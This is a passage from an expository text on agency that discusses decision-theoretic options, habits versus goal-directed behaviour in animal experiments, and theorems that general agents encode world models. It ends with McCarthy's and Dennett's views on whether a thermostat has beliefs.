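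Critics of Hedden conclude that options must be partly external, or dependent on facts outside the agent's mind. These critics keep the requirement that agents be able to take their options, because telling people to do what they can't is pointless. The drawback is that people can be wrong about their options without being irrational, but this seems acceptable because people are often wrong about what they can do.

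Hedden and Schwarz would rather treat cases with demons as outside the scope of decision theory. Mullen keeps the idea that the agent's perspective determines the options, but relaxes the requirement that the agent be able to carry them out in full. In Mullen's view, the agent ought to do as much of the best option as they can. If the demon strikes down a swimmer while they are still deciding, they have presumably met this standard.

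### Options as commands

Schwarz has another objection to treating options as decisions, which doesn't depend on demons. Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different positions, and "decide to shoot" doesn't distinguish them. A swimmer likewise changes direction and rhythm as the waves change, and "decide to swim" covers all these variations.

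A more precise description doesn't help. If someone offered the marksman a prize for deciding to put his joints under one exact combination of forces, he probably wouldn't win it, because he doesn't know which of his decisions has that effect. That wouldn't make him irrational. There may be no description that is detailed enough to pick out a single position and familiar enough for him to recognise.

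Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. Suppose a robot has a motor command that usually moves it left. The robot represents this command by a tag, which could be any symbol. It might expect that choosing the tag will move it left with probability 0.8 and leave it in place with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor may be slippery, it might change both probabilities to 0.5. It can also improve these estimates by choosing the tag and observing what happens.

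The tag represents the command only because choosing the tag reliably produces that command, and it doesn't describe the command or the movement. Schwarz proposes that we model human choices in the same way. The swimmer's option would then be a tag for whatever brain state would send them into the water, and they would assign a probability of 0.6 to reaching the child if they chose it. There can be a different tag for each way of swimming, and the swimmer can have these tags without being certain of any fact about their body or the sea.

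In a real decision table, "take the bus" is usually a good enough label for a row, because the chance of being unable to get on the bus rarely affects the choice. When failure matters more, as it does for the swimmer, we can write "try to swim" or "decide to swim" instead. Schwarz doesn't suggest replacing these labels with meaningless symbols.

Schwarz's tags are given in advance, since a robot's designer knows which commands it has. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, asks how an agent could work out which things are under its control. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to its own actions and to everything else, and the theory doesn't distinguish the actions from the rest. Herrmann suggests that an agent sees itself as controlling something when the agent's probabilities for that thing track how desirable it is.

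For example, if the swimmer learns that the lifeguard has gone home, going into the water becomes more desirable, and the swimmer will also think they are more likely to go in. A weak current becomes more desirable too, but the swimmer has no reason to think it more likely. Reaching the child is an intermediate case, because it becomes more likely as the swimmer becomes more inclined to go in, but its probability can't rise above 0.6 unless the swimmer learns something new about their strength or the sea.

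### Option uncertainty

Bradley uses the term "option uncertainty" for not knowing what an action would lead to, even given the state of the world as the table describes it. If it rains, taking an umbrella should keep you dry, but the umbrella may have holes, or the wind may turn it inside out or blow the rain in from the side. We can say either that you know your options and are unsure of their outcomes, or that you are unsure whether "stay dry by taking the umbrella" is one of your options. Bradley thinks it matters little which description we use.

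One way to deal with option uncertainty is to divide the states more finely until each option has a definite outcome in each state. The swimmer could add columns for the current, the cold and their own fitness. But they may not be able to think of every relevant condition, and if the world is partly random, even a complete list wouldn't determine the outcome. A shortcut is to define the states by what the options would lead to, as in the swimmer's table, where "strong enough" just means that the swimmer would reach the child if they set out.

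The swimmer could also make the outcome vaguer. Setting out is certain to put the swimmer in the water on the way to the child, and the swimmer could give this outcome a utility of 2, which takes into account the uncertainty about what happens next. Finally, the swimmer could do without states and judge directly that setting out would have a 0.6 probability of success.

All three methods give setting out to swim a score of 2, but they require different judgements. Someone who has often swum in the sea may be able to estimate their chance of success without being able to list what it depends on. Similarly, Bradley argues that you can judge how likely the umbrella is to keep you dry without having thought of everything that could go wrong.

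This makes the dispute about acts and decisions look less important, since the swimmer will get the right advice from any table that counts the danger of failure somewhere. Hedden denies that the dispute is only about where to count that danger, because decisions can have good or bad effects of their own. Schwarz mentions people who are so anxious about a choice that it is reasonable for them to decide just to stop worrying. A table that lists only acts leaves out this relief.

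### Bringing options to mind

The swimmer's table may also be missing an option, which no change to its scores can correct. There might be a lifebuoy on a post behind the swimmer, and throwing it might be better than either swimming or fetching help. If the swimmer doesn't think of throwing it, that option won't be in the table.

Bradley discusses a similar problem with states. A businessman deciding on an investment may suspect that some future technology will affect it, without knowing which one. He can add a column for "anything else", but he has no basis for filling in its probability or outcomes. Adding a row for "anything else" is even less useful, because nobody can carry out an action they haven't thought of. The swimmer can only look for more options, which takes time the child may not have.

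Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that an agent could almost always keep searching for better options. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is slightly better because it is closer. Delivering the document to the second office and then recharging the battery is better than just delivering it to the first, but delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still. An agent can nearly always make a worse plan better than its rival by adding steps that achieve something else. Pollock concludes that "the best option" isn't well defined outside simplified problems, and that agents should adopt good plans and improve them when they find better ones.

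Pollock also shows that a list can include every relevant action and still omit the best option. In his example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck built to carry one ton. It could take the gold, take the silver, or take both at once and risk damaging the springs. If delivering each metal adds 5 to the score, the risk to the springs subtracts 2, and the fuel for a second trip subtracts 1, then taking both at once is the best single action, with a score of 8. But taking the gold and then going back for the silver scores 9. The agent will find this option only if it considers combinations of actions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

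People evidently manage with short lists of options. Johnson and Raab (2003) found that the options handball players thought of early tended to be better than those they thought of later. If the first few options are usually the best, a player loses little by stopping there, and searching longer could lead to a worse choice if they settle on a later option. This may depend on experience, however. Someone new to a task, such as rescuing a person, has less reason to trust their first idea.

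Morris, Phillips, Huang and Cushman (2021) propose that options come to mind because they have generally been valuable in the past, and that people then choose between them by comparing their value in the present situation. A lifeguard who has made most rescues by swimming would think of swimming first, even on a day when the current was too strong, but could still choose to take a boat after comparing the two.

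This division of labour saves effort, because the lifeguard doesn't have to work out what every possible action would achieve today. Its predictable weakness is that an action that is usually a bad idea may not come to mind on the rare occasion when it is the best one, and then comparing the other options carefully won't help. Switching off the heating for the whole house because one floor is too hot seems to be such an action.

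### Fixed menus

A thermostat doesn't have to think of options, decide when to stop looking for them, or judge whether it can carry them out, because an engineer has already dealt with these problems. The engineer limited the options to switching on, switching off and doing nothing, ignored the many other things that could affect a room's temperature, and connected each option to a signal that would normally carry it out.

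A thermostat has options in McCarthy and Hayes's sense. If we cut its output line in a cold room, we could feed in the signal for either "on" or "off", so the thermostat can turn the heater on and can also leave it off. But McCarthy and Hayes point out that "can" in this sense may depend more on a machine's place in the system than on the machine itself. Any device connected to the same wire would have the same two options, even a switch permanently stuck in one position.

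Some sets of options are less fixed than the thermostat's. A chess program works out a new list of legal moves in each position, but the rules of chess specify how to do this and guarantee that it can make every move on the list. A jumping spider choosing a route to its prey has to find the possible routes by looking, and it may not be able to complete them.

A fixed menu of options also stays the same when the agent's abilities change. McCarthy imagines that someone has cut the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. He would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, and its set point is unchanged. In Bradley's terms, the thermostat has kept its representation, belief and standard of value but lost every option that made a difference to the room, and it cannot detect the loss.

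An engineer could partly correct this by adding a sensor to each valve and a rule that switches off the furnace whenever a valve fails to close. The heating in McCarthy's house would then respond to the fault much as the household did. But the engineer would have to think in advance of switching off the furnace, and a different fault, such as a sensor that reports a stuck valve as closed, would need another rule.

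## Judging what each option would bring about

An agent that can turn a heater on or off still needs some view of what each action would lead to in order to work out which is better. Bradley says that a thermostat makes no judgement of this kind. We can test for such judgements by changing what an action brings about or how much the agent wants the result. An agent that chooses actions for their results should behave differently as soon as it learns of the change, even before it tries the action again.

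### Stored values and computed values

Suppose a rat gets a food pellet worth 10 whenever it presses a lever. One way to learn from this is to store a value Q for pressing and update it after each press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Here r is the value of what the press brought, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the difference between the reward the rat received and the reward it expected. With α = 0.5 and Q starting at 0, the stored value rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and approaches 10. The rat needs to remember only this number, which contains no information about pellets.

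The other way is to use a world model. The rat stores the information that pressing brings a pellet, and combines it with what a pellet is worth now:

V(press) = Σ P(outcome | press) × U(outcome).

This is the sum along a row of a decision table. If the pellet is certain to come, V is also 10, so after training the two methods give the same recommendation.

An experimenter can make the computed and stored values differ by devaluing the pellets. The rat eats some pellets away from the lever and then becomes ill, so it no longer wants them. The computed value of pressing falls to 0 at once, because U(pellet) is now 0. The stored value stays at 10 and falls only when the rat presses the lever again.

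| | After training | After the illness | After one more press | After two more presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Computed value | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stored values are quick to use. An agent that looks ten steps ahead with two actions at each step has 1,024 sequences to consider, while an agent with stored values only has to compare two numbers.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action brings about and on how much the agent now wants that result. A situation triggers a habit because the action was rewarded in the past, regardless of what its result is worth now. The situation could trigger the action directly, without a stored number, but either way devaluing the pellets has no immediate effect.

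### Rats and unwanted food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) carried out this test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then conditioned one group to dislike the food from the lever and a control group to dislike the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, the first group pressed it less than the control group.

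During this test the lever produced no food. If it had, the rats would have learned from receiving something they disliked, so a stored value would have fallen too. Without food, r is 0 for both groups, and their stored values should fall at the same rate. Stored values therefore can't explain why one group pressed less.

The control group makes other explanations less likely. Both groups had acquired an aversion, so general discomfort or a dislike of the test box would have affected both. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within each session. A later test, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

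However, the rats didn't stop pressing completely. Dickinson later suggested that some of the remaining presses were habitual, which would mean that the same action in the same rat can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

A rat may also have to learn what an outcome is worth to it. In a 1992 experiment, Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they hadn't eaten before, and then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger made them press more only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. The other rats could have known that pressing brought the food and still have had an out-of-date U(food), because changing what an animal needs doesn't automatically change how much it wants a particular thing.

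### How an action becomes a habit

The amount of training can change the result of the devaluation test. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less once the food was devalued, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The rats with more training had more evidence about what the lever did, but seemed to make less use of that evidence.

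Dickinson argued in 1985 that what matters is whether a rat experiences the connection between pressing a lever more and getting more food, not how much training it has had. Early on, the rat sometimes presses and sometimes doesn't, so it experiences this connection. After long training, it presses at a steady, high rate and no longer sees what happens when it doesn't press.

If this is right, a weak connection between how fast a rat presses and how much food it gets should produce habits without long training. Suppose one lever gives a pellet for every ten presses. A rat that presses 20 times a minute gets two pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times gets four. Another lever makes a pellet available about once a minute, and the next press delivers it, so both rats would get about one pellet a minute. Dickinson found that limited training on schedules like the second also favours habits.

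Klossek and colleagues (2011) found support for this explanation in an experiment with young children. The children learned two actions that played different cartoon clips. Some could choose between the actions during training, while others had only one action available at a time. The experimenters matched how often the two groups performed each action. They then showed the children one of the clips until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the children who had been able to choose preferred the action that played the other clip, while the rest chose both actions equally often.

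In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a different explanation, in which the brain has both stored values and a world model and relies on whichever is less uncertain. A world model makes better use of limited experience, since one fact about the lever can affect many values. With enough experience, the stored values become reliable, and errors from calculating with an imperfect model matter more. On this account, relying on habit after long training is reasonable as long as the food keeps its value.

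Habits have been surprisingly hard to produce in people in the same way. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Two used tasks in which people learned to avoid something unpleasant, and one tested whether people would mistakenly respond for outcomes that had lost their value. The other two tried to replicate the only published experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation. Extensive training did not reduce sensitivity to devaluation in any of the five.

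This doesn't imply that people have no habits. A few sessions in a laboratory may be too little practice to form one, and people who know they are being tested may take more care than they do at home. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues found that people who had practised key presses for several days tended to make the old response after the correct one had changed, but only if they had to respond quickly. A habit may therefore not show in a test that gives people time to think.

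Failing a devaluation test also does not prove that an action is a habit. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may have forgotten which food the lever brings, or may not have learned to dislike that food enough. Passing the test is better evidence than failing it, because a rat can hardly press less specifically for the devalued food unless it has some internal link between that food and the lever.

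### Changing what an action does

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. As summarised in *GOALIATH*, a paper that sets out a theory of goal-directed behaviour, the belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that the agent in some sense wants the outcome.

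The thermostat shows why both are needed, because it responds to a change in the goal but not to a change in what its action does. Suppose the heater is on in a room at 18 degrees and someone turns the dial down from 20 to 16. The heater goes off at once, with no need for more heating to reveal that warmth has lost its value. By this measure, the thermostat is more sensitive to devaluation than an overtrained rat. But a thermostat wired to an air conditioner by mistake goes on cooling a cold room.

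Chicks can behave in a similar way. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that always moved in the same direction as the chick. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so a chick that started a metre away could reach it by walking two metres towards it. For the other 20, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so walking towards it widened the gap. To reach this cup from a metre away, a chick had to walk a metre away from it while the cup moved two metres and caught up.

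The chicks with the slower cup did well. This alone would tell us little, because a chick would walk towards food whether it was trying to reach the food or the sight of it triggered walking. The chicks with the faster cup kept chasing it, which drove it away. They seem to have approached the food without regard to the effect of approaching.

The lack of a world model doesn't fully explain the chicks' failure. Even an agent with only stored values should eventually have learned to walk away, provided it sometimes did so by chance and got food as a result. The chicks' tendency to approach food was apparently too strong for the experiment to reverse. Chicks may still act on knowledge of consequences in less unusual situations.

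Three kinds of controller differ in how they respond to the two kinds of change. The entries for stored values apply to a controller that uses the same set of values for every setting of the goal.

| Controller | The goal changes | The action has the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Adjusts at once | Never adjusts |
| Stored values | Adjusts by trying the action again | Adjusts by trying the action again |
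| World model | Adjusts at once | Adjusts as soon as it corrects the model |

Experimenters can also make an action useless without reversing its effect. Suppose pressing a lever in any given second brings a reward with probability 0.05. If the experimenter starts to give free rewards with the same probability in the seconds when the rat doesn't press, then

P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

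Lynn Hammond reported in 1980 that rats press much less once this difference is zero. Stored values could also explain this, because the value of doing nothing would gradually rise to equal the value of pressing.

In a stricter version, a rat has two actions that earn different foods, and one of those foods is also given for free. Anthony Dickinson and Charles Mulatero found in 1989 that rats then cut back most on the action that earns that same food. Stored values that don't record which food an action brings can't easily explain this. But rats may also get tired of a food they receive more often, in which case the experiment would partly be another test of devaluation.

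*GOALIATH* suggests that even the two criteria may involve more theory than necessary. It distinguishes the goals that shape what an individual pursues, with or without awareness, from the goals that observers use to make sense of its behaviour. Whichever way the chick runs, an observer can say that its goal is to reach the cup. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria are useful because they require evidence about the chick that this description doesn't provide.

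### The two-step task

Devaluation experiments give each participant only a few chances to show whether they are using stored or computed values. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), Daw and colleagues introduced a task that can distinguish the two over many choices, without devaluing anything.

A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to one pair of new symbols, X, with probability 0.7 and to another pair, Y, with probability 0.3. For symbol B, the probabilities are reversed. The participant then chooses a symbol from the pair that appears and may win money. The chances of winning with the symbols in X and Y change slowly, so there is always something to learn.

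Trials with an unlikely transition show which method a participant is using. Suppose a participant chooses A, gets the less likely pair Y, and wins money. If they store a value for A and update it based on the eventual outcome, they should choose A again. If they use a world model, they should conclude that Y is now a good pair to get and choose B, which leads to Y more often.

With some numbers, suppose the participant previously thought that the best symbol in each pair had a 0.4 chance of bringing money, and that A and B each had a stored value of 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the win raises the estimate for Y to 0.7. The computed values are then

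V(A) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

V(B) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61.

A's stored value has risen to 0.7 while B's is still 0.4, so the two methods lead to different choices of symbol.

| Last trial | Stored values favour | A world model favours |
|---|---|---|
| Likely transition, money | Repeating the choice | Repeating the choice |
| Unlikely transition, money | Repeating the choice | Switching |
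| Likely transition, no money | Switching | Switching |
| Unlikely transition, no money | Switching | Repeating the choice |

Daw and colleagues found that participants' choices reflected both stored values and a world model. Participants were generally more likely to repeat a choice after winning, as expected from stored values, but this effect was stronger after a likely transition, as expected from a world model. Activity in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in learning from reward, also reflected both kinds of value. Many later studies used the task to measure how much a person relies on stored values and how much on a world model.

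Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this use of the task in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* (2020). When they gave participants more detailed instructions, with a story explaining why the transitions happened, participants chose almost entirely as someone using a world model would. In the usual version, many participants misunderstood important features of the task.

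A participant with a mistaken world model can look like one who partly relies on stored values. Suppose someone believes that symbol A is unlucky and lowers the chance of winning money from whatever pair comes next. If they choose A and win after an unlikely transition, they may decide that A is less unlucky than they thought and choose it again. They have reasoned from a model, but in the table, the repeated choice counts as evidence of stored values. Feher da Silva and Hare showed by simulation that purely model-based agents with such misconceptions can produce the usual mixed pattern of choices.

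An agent that isn't planning can also look as if it is. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that an agent could learn a rule such as "after winning at Y, choose B" by treating the last trial's result as part of the present situation. It can then follow the rule without predicting what B will bring. Such shortcuts are possible when a task repeats a few kinds of choice many times.

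### Recovering a world model from behaviour

An agent could pass even a devaluation test using shortcuts if it had a separate stored response for each goal it might be given. The number of responses would grow quickly with the number of goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at enough multi-step goals, its responses must encode an accurate world model, regardless of how it acquired those responses.

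Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state is actual, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A world model is an approximation of the probabilities

P(s′ | s, a),

the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

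A goal is to reach a certain state or perform a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can consist of several sub-goals in order, and their number is its depth, *n*. Alternatives can be joined by "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To repair the machine, the robot must perform a particular series of actions, each with the right result, while it only has to reach the engineer eventually.

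An agent, for the purposes of the theorem, is anything that takes a goal and a history of what has happened and returns an action, without randomness. Its failure rate δ says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest possible P(success).

If the best possible robot would deal with the faulty machine 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The definition requires only competence, whereas Savage's theorem requires the agent to have consistent preferences.

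The theorem says that the agent's responses alone determine an estimate of each transition probability *p*, with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a true probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, the largest possible error is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. Increasing the depth to 401 halves the largest possible error.

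The estimate in the proof comes from offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a lever that produces a pellet with probability *p*, and its goal involves pressing it 50 times. The robot succeeds if it begins with action *a* and then gets at most *k* pellets, or if it begins with action *b* and then gets more than *k*, so its first action is a bet on one of these outcomes. The goal has a depth of 101 because each press adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the lever and one for the result, and the first action adds one more.

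When *k* is small, "more than *k*" is the better bet. The best possible agent switches to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches the median number of pellets. If *p* is 0.5, the probability of getting more than 24 pellets is about 0.56, and so is the probability of getting at most 25. The agent therefore switches at *k* = 25, and 25/50 gives the right value of *p*.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 might switch a little early or late, because when two bets are nearly equally good, the worse one is good enough. If it switched at 25, *p* would have to be between about 0.485 and 0.515. This range is much narrower than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem's simple formula also has to cover much less favourable cases.

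The formula shows that even unreliable agents must encode a good deal about the world if their goals are deep enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but with a depth of 901, its maximum error for a probability of 0.5 is about 0.075. But an agent can be ignorant of rare events. If the lever produces a pellet 1% of the time, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 allow an error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself.

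Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Using goals of depth 50, they recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. But these agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment tested whether the method can find an existing model, not whether agents trained without one acquire it.

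### Agents with only immediate goals

The bets reveal *p* because they depend on many presses. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals must be achieved immediately after its first action, even the best possible agent's responses don't narrow down the possible values of any transition probability.

Suppose a rat wants a pellet at the next step and always presses a lever rather than pulling a chain. If this is the best choice, the lever must be at least as likely as the chain to produce a pellet. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01, or equal. The proof uses the last case, in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

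Under the theorem, an agent with immediate goals may have a world model but need not reveal one. A thermostat is close to this case because it can do its job well by responding correctly to the present reading.

An agent needs to know more about probabilities when it plans ahead. If it wants a single pellet, it can choose the lever without knowing how often the lever works. But to decide whether 50 presses are likely to bring enough pellets, or whether to look for food elsewhere, it needs an estimate close to the actual probability that a press brings a pellet.

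### Encoding a model and consulting it

Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem proves that the agent's responses encode a world model, but doesn't prove that the agent uses it, for example to plan. In the lever example, the proof needs only about 50 of the agent's responses to estimate *p*. A machine could store these in a list, with "bet on more than *k*" for each *k* below 25 and "bet on at most *k*" from 25 onwards. Someone who read the list could work out that the lever succeeds about half the time, but the machine would only look up the right line, without ever predicting what the lever will do.

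Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term "world model" for very different things, and that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The recoded heating controller was a similar case, but its hidden information was an estimate of the temperature, whereas a policy's would be about what the agent's actions lead to.

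Bradley's claim about the thermostat concerns what causes its actions, so encoding isn't enough to answer it. A better test is to change the part of an agent that seems to store an action's effects and see whether its choices change accordingly. Suppose an engineer edits a robot's model to represent the lever as producing nothing. If the robot consults the model, it should stop using the lever for every goal that involves pellets. The list of bets has no single entry for what the lever produces, so changing one line would leave the others as they were. Interpretability researchers run a similar test when they alter a feature inside a neural network and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed.

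Savage's method also differs from that of Richens and colleagues in that it finds the probabilities that best fit an agent's choices, whether or not they are accurate. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to fit a world model and utilities even to random behaviour. Their method recovers the actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same questions recover that model, including its mistakes.

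Even a perfect model of transition probabilities generally can't tell an agent what would have happened if it had acted differently, as Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Suppose a lever and a chain each produce a pellet half the time, and a rat presses the lever and gets nothing. The chain might always work when the lever fails, or it might fail whenever the lever fails, and both probabilities would still be 0.5. The rat doesn't need to know which is true to decide what to do next, but it would need to know to judge whether it should regret pressing the lever.

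### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that sees the actual state and never acts at random. Two papers in 2026 relaxed both assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) uses the same kind of bet and looks for the value of *k* at which an agent's preference shifts from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*".

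Randomness makes the estimate less precise. For *N* attempts, the error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L*/*N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*, where *L* = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

With 50 attempts, a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never acts at random. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its bet will succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, even though its choices carry no information about the lever.

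Cifuentes proves that the same result holds when the agent can't see which state it is in. Surprisingly, this includes a world in which every state looks the same. The result holds there because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent may reach without knowing it. For goals like the 50 presses, which have no time limit, such an agent can do as well as possible by using all of its knowledge to make its opening bet and then moving at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could do as well as possible without knowing the underlying world.

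Nayebi avoids this oddity by asking the agent to predict its own observations. A typical bet is on whether a certain reading will follow a certain series of actions. Nayebi also requires a low failure rate only on average, so the agent may do badly on some bets.

Suppose the reading will follow with probability 0.8. Betting on it succeeds 80% of the time and betting against it 20%. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability *w*, it succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6*w*, which falls short of the best possible rate, 0.8, by a proportion of 0.75*w*. An agent whose shortfall is 3% therefore makes the wrong bet 4% of the time.

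Bets like this show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting may not reveal more, since an agent should bet the same way at 0.6 as at 0.9. Letting the agent choose between betting on the reading and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance, narrows the probability further. If an agent that bets well prefers the reading to a 0.7 lottery but prefers a 0.9 lottery to the reading, the reading's probability must be between 0.7 and 0.9. This resembles the earlier method of comparing heavy traffic with a draw from a bag of balls, except that here the bets reflect the true probabilities because the agent is competent.

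Nayebi's other main result concerns memory. A thermostat can read 20 while the heater is on and the room is warming, or while the heater is off and the room is cooling. Suppose that if nobody touches the switch, the next reading will be higher with probability 0.8 when the heater is on and 0.2 when it is off. An agent that knows only the present reading has to bet the same way in both cases. If the cases are equally common, it will fall short of the best possible by an average of 37.5%, however it bets. To do better, it must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

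An ordinary thermostat retains this in the position of its switch, so it could make the right bets if someone connected the switch to a device that placed them. But the theorem only requires an agent's memory to preserve distinctions that its tasks test, and the thermostat's own task doesn't involve predicting the next reading.

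## Whether a thermostat really has beliefs and desires

When a room gets cold, a thermostat's metal strip bends and the heater comes on. People can agree on this and still disagree about whether the thermostat believes the room is cold, because they disagree about what else, if anything, a system needs to have beliefs.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy thinks we may ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. An ascription is a function B(*s*, *p*), which is true if the machine believes the sentence *p* in state *s*. The machine doesn't have to contain the sentence. We choose the language of *p* for our own convenience, so a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding that concept.

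Since anyone could write down such a function for anything, McCarthy gives criteria for a good one. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of some of the others, change in a reasonable way as information comes in, and be as consistent as possible. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should believe what it asserts unless it has some reason to lie. We should ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what the machine does. By this standard a stone has no beliefs, because they wouldn't help explain anything it does.

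The thermostat's three beliefs (too cold, too hot and OK) meet these criteria fairly well. It never holds two of them at once, so they can't conflict. They come from observation, and they lead to signals that serve its one goal, that the room be OK. It does no reasoning and has no beliefs about its own beliefs. Economy rules out ascribing any further beliefs to it, so McCarthy says it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

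McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing these three beliefs to it, and that the example is partly meant to provoke. Ascribing them is modestly useful for describing thermostats in general, because the same beliefs fit a thermostat with a metal strip and one with an electronic sensor.

Ascribing beliefs is more useful for systems that are harder to understand. McCarthy gives the example of a shared computer that won't run someone's program. An engineer might ask whether the computer believes that the user doesn't want to run the program, that it has just run, or that the user has no computing time left. The engineer can often test these possibilities without knowing much about how the system works internally. But complexity alone doesn't make it useful to ascribe beliefs. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe any beliefs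 or goals to a car.

More than one ascription may meet the criteria. McCarthy compares the problem to breaking a cipher, where two quite different solutions almost never both make sense unless the message is very short. The thermostat is like a very short message, so we could instead give it one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy would prefer this ascription if we wanted to discuss errors in its thermometer.

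McCarthy's solution is that a system believes something only if every reasonably good ascription implies that it does. In a room at 15 degrees, both ascriptions imply that the thermostat believes the room is too cold. Only one implies that it believes the room is at 15 degrees, so by this rule it doesn't have that belief.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) starts with the ways we predict what things will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about a thing's materials. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but someone who filled it with liquid helium would need the physical stance to predict what it would do.

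When we take the intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a believer is just a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, and that its beliefs are the ones we attribute to it under the most predictive interpretation.

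The lectern in a lecture hall seems to be a counterexample, but Dennett replies that attributing beliefs and desires to it gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up the belief and desire to match.

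One might similarly object that a thermostat has no beliefs because an engineer can understand it without attributing any to it. Dennett calls the intentional interpretation of a thermostat a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people who don't understand machinery. But the same reasoning could exclude people. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. If having beliefs depended on whether an observer needed to attribute them, we would count as having beliefs for one another but not for the Martians.

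Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still not notice that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

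Thermostats show a small pattern of this kind. Replacing a thermostat's metal strip with an electronic sensor changes nearly all the physical details, but it still turns the heater on when the room is too cold. There is therefore a better case for attributing beliefs and desires to the thermostat than to the lectern, though a simple rule about when the switch opens and closes describes the pattern just as well.

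### What the thermostat's states are about

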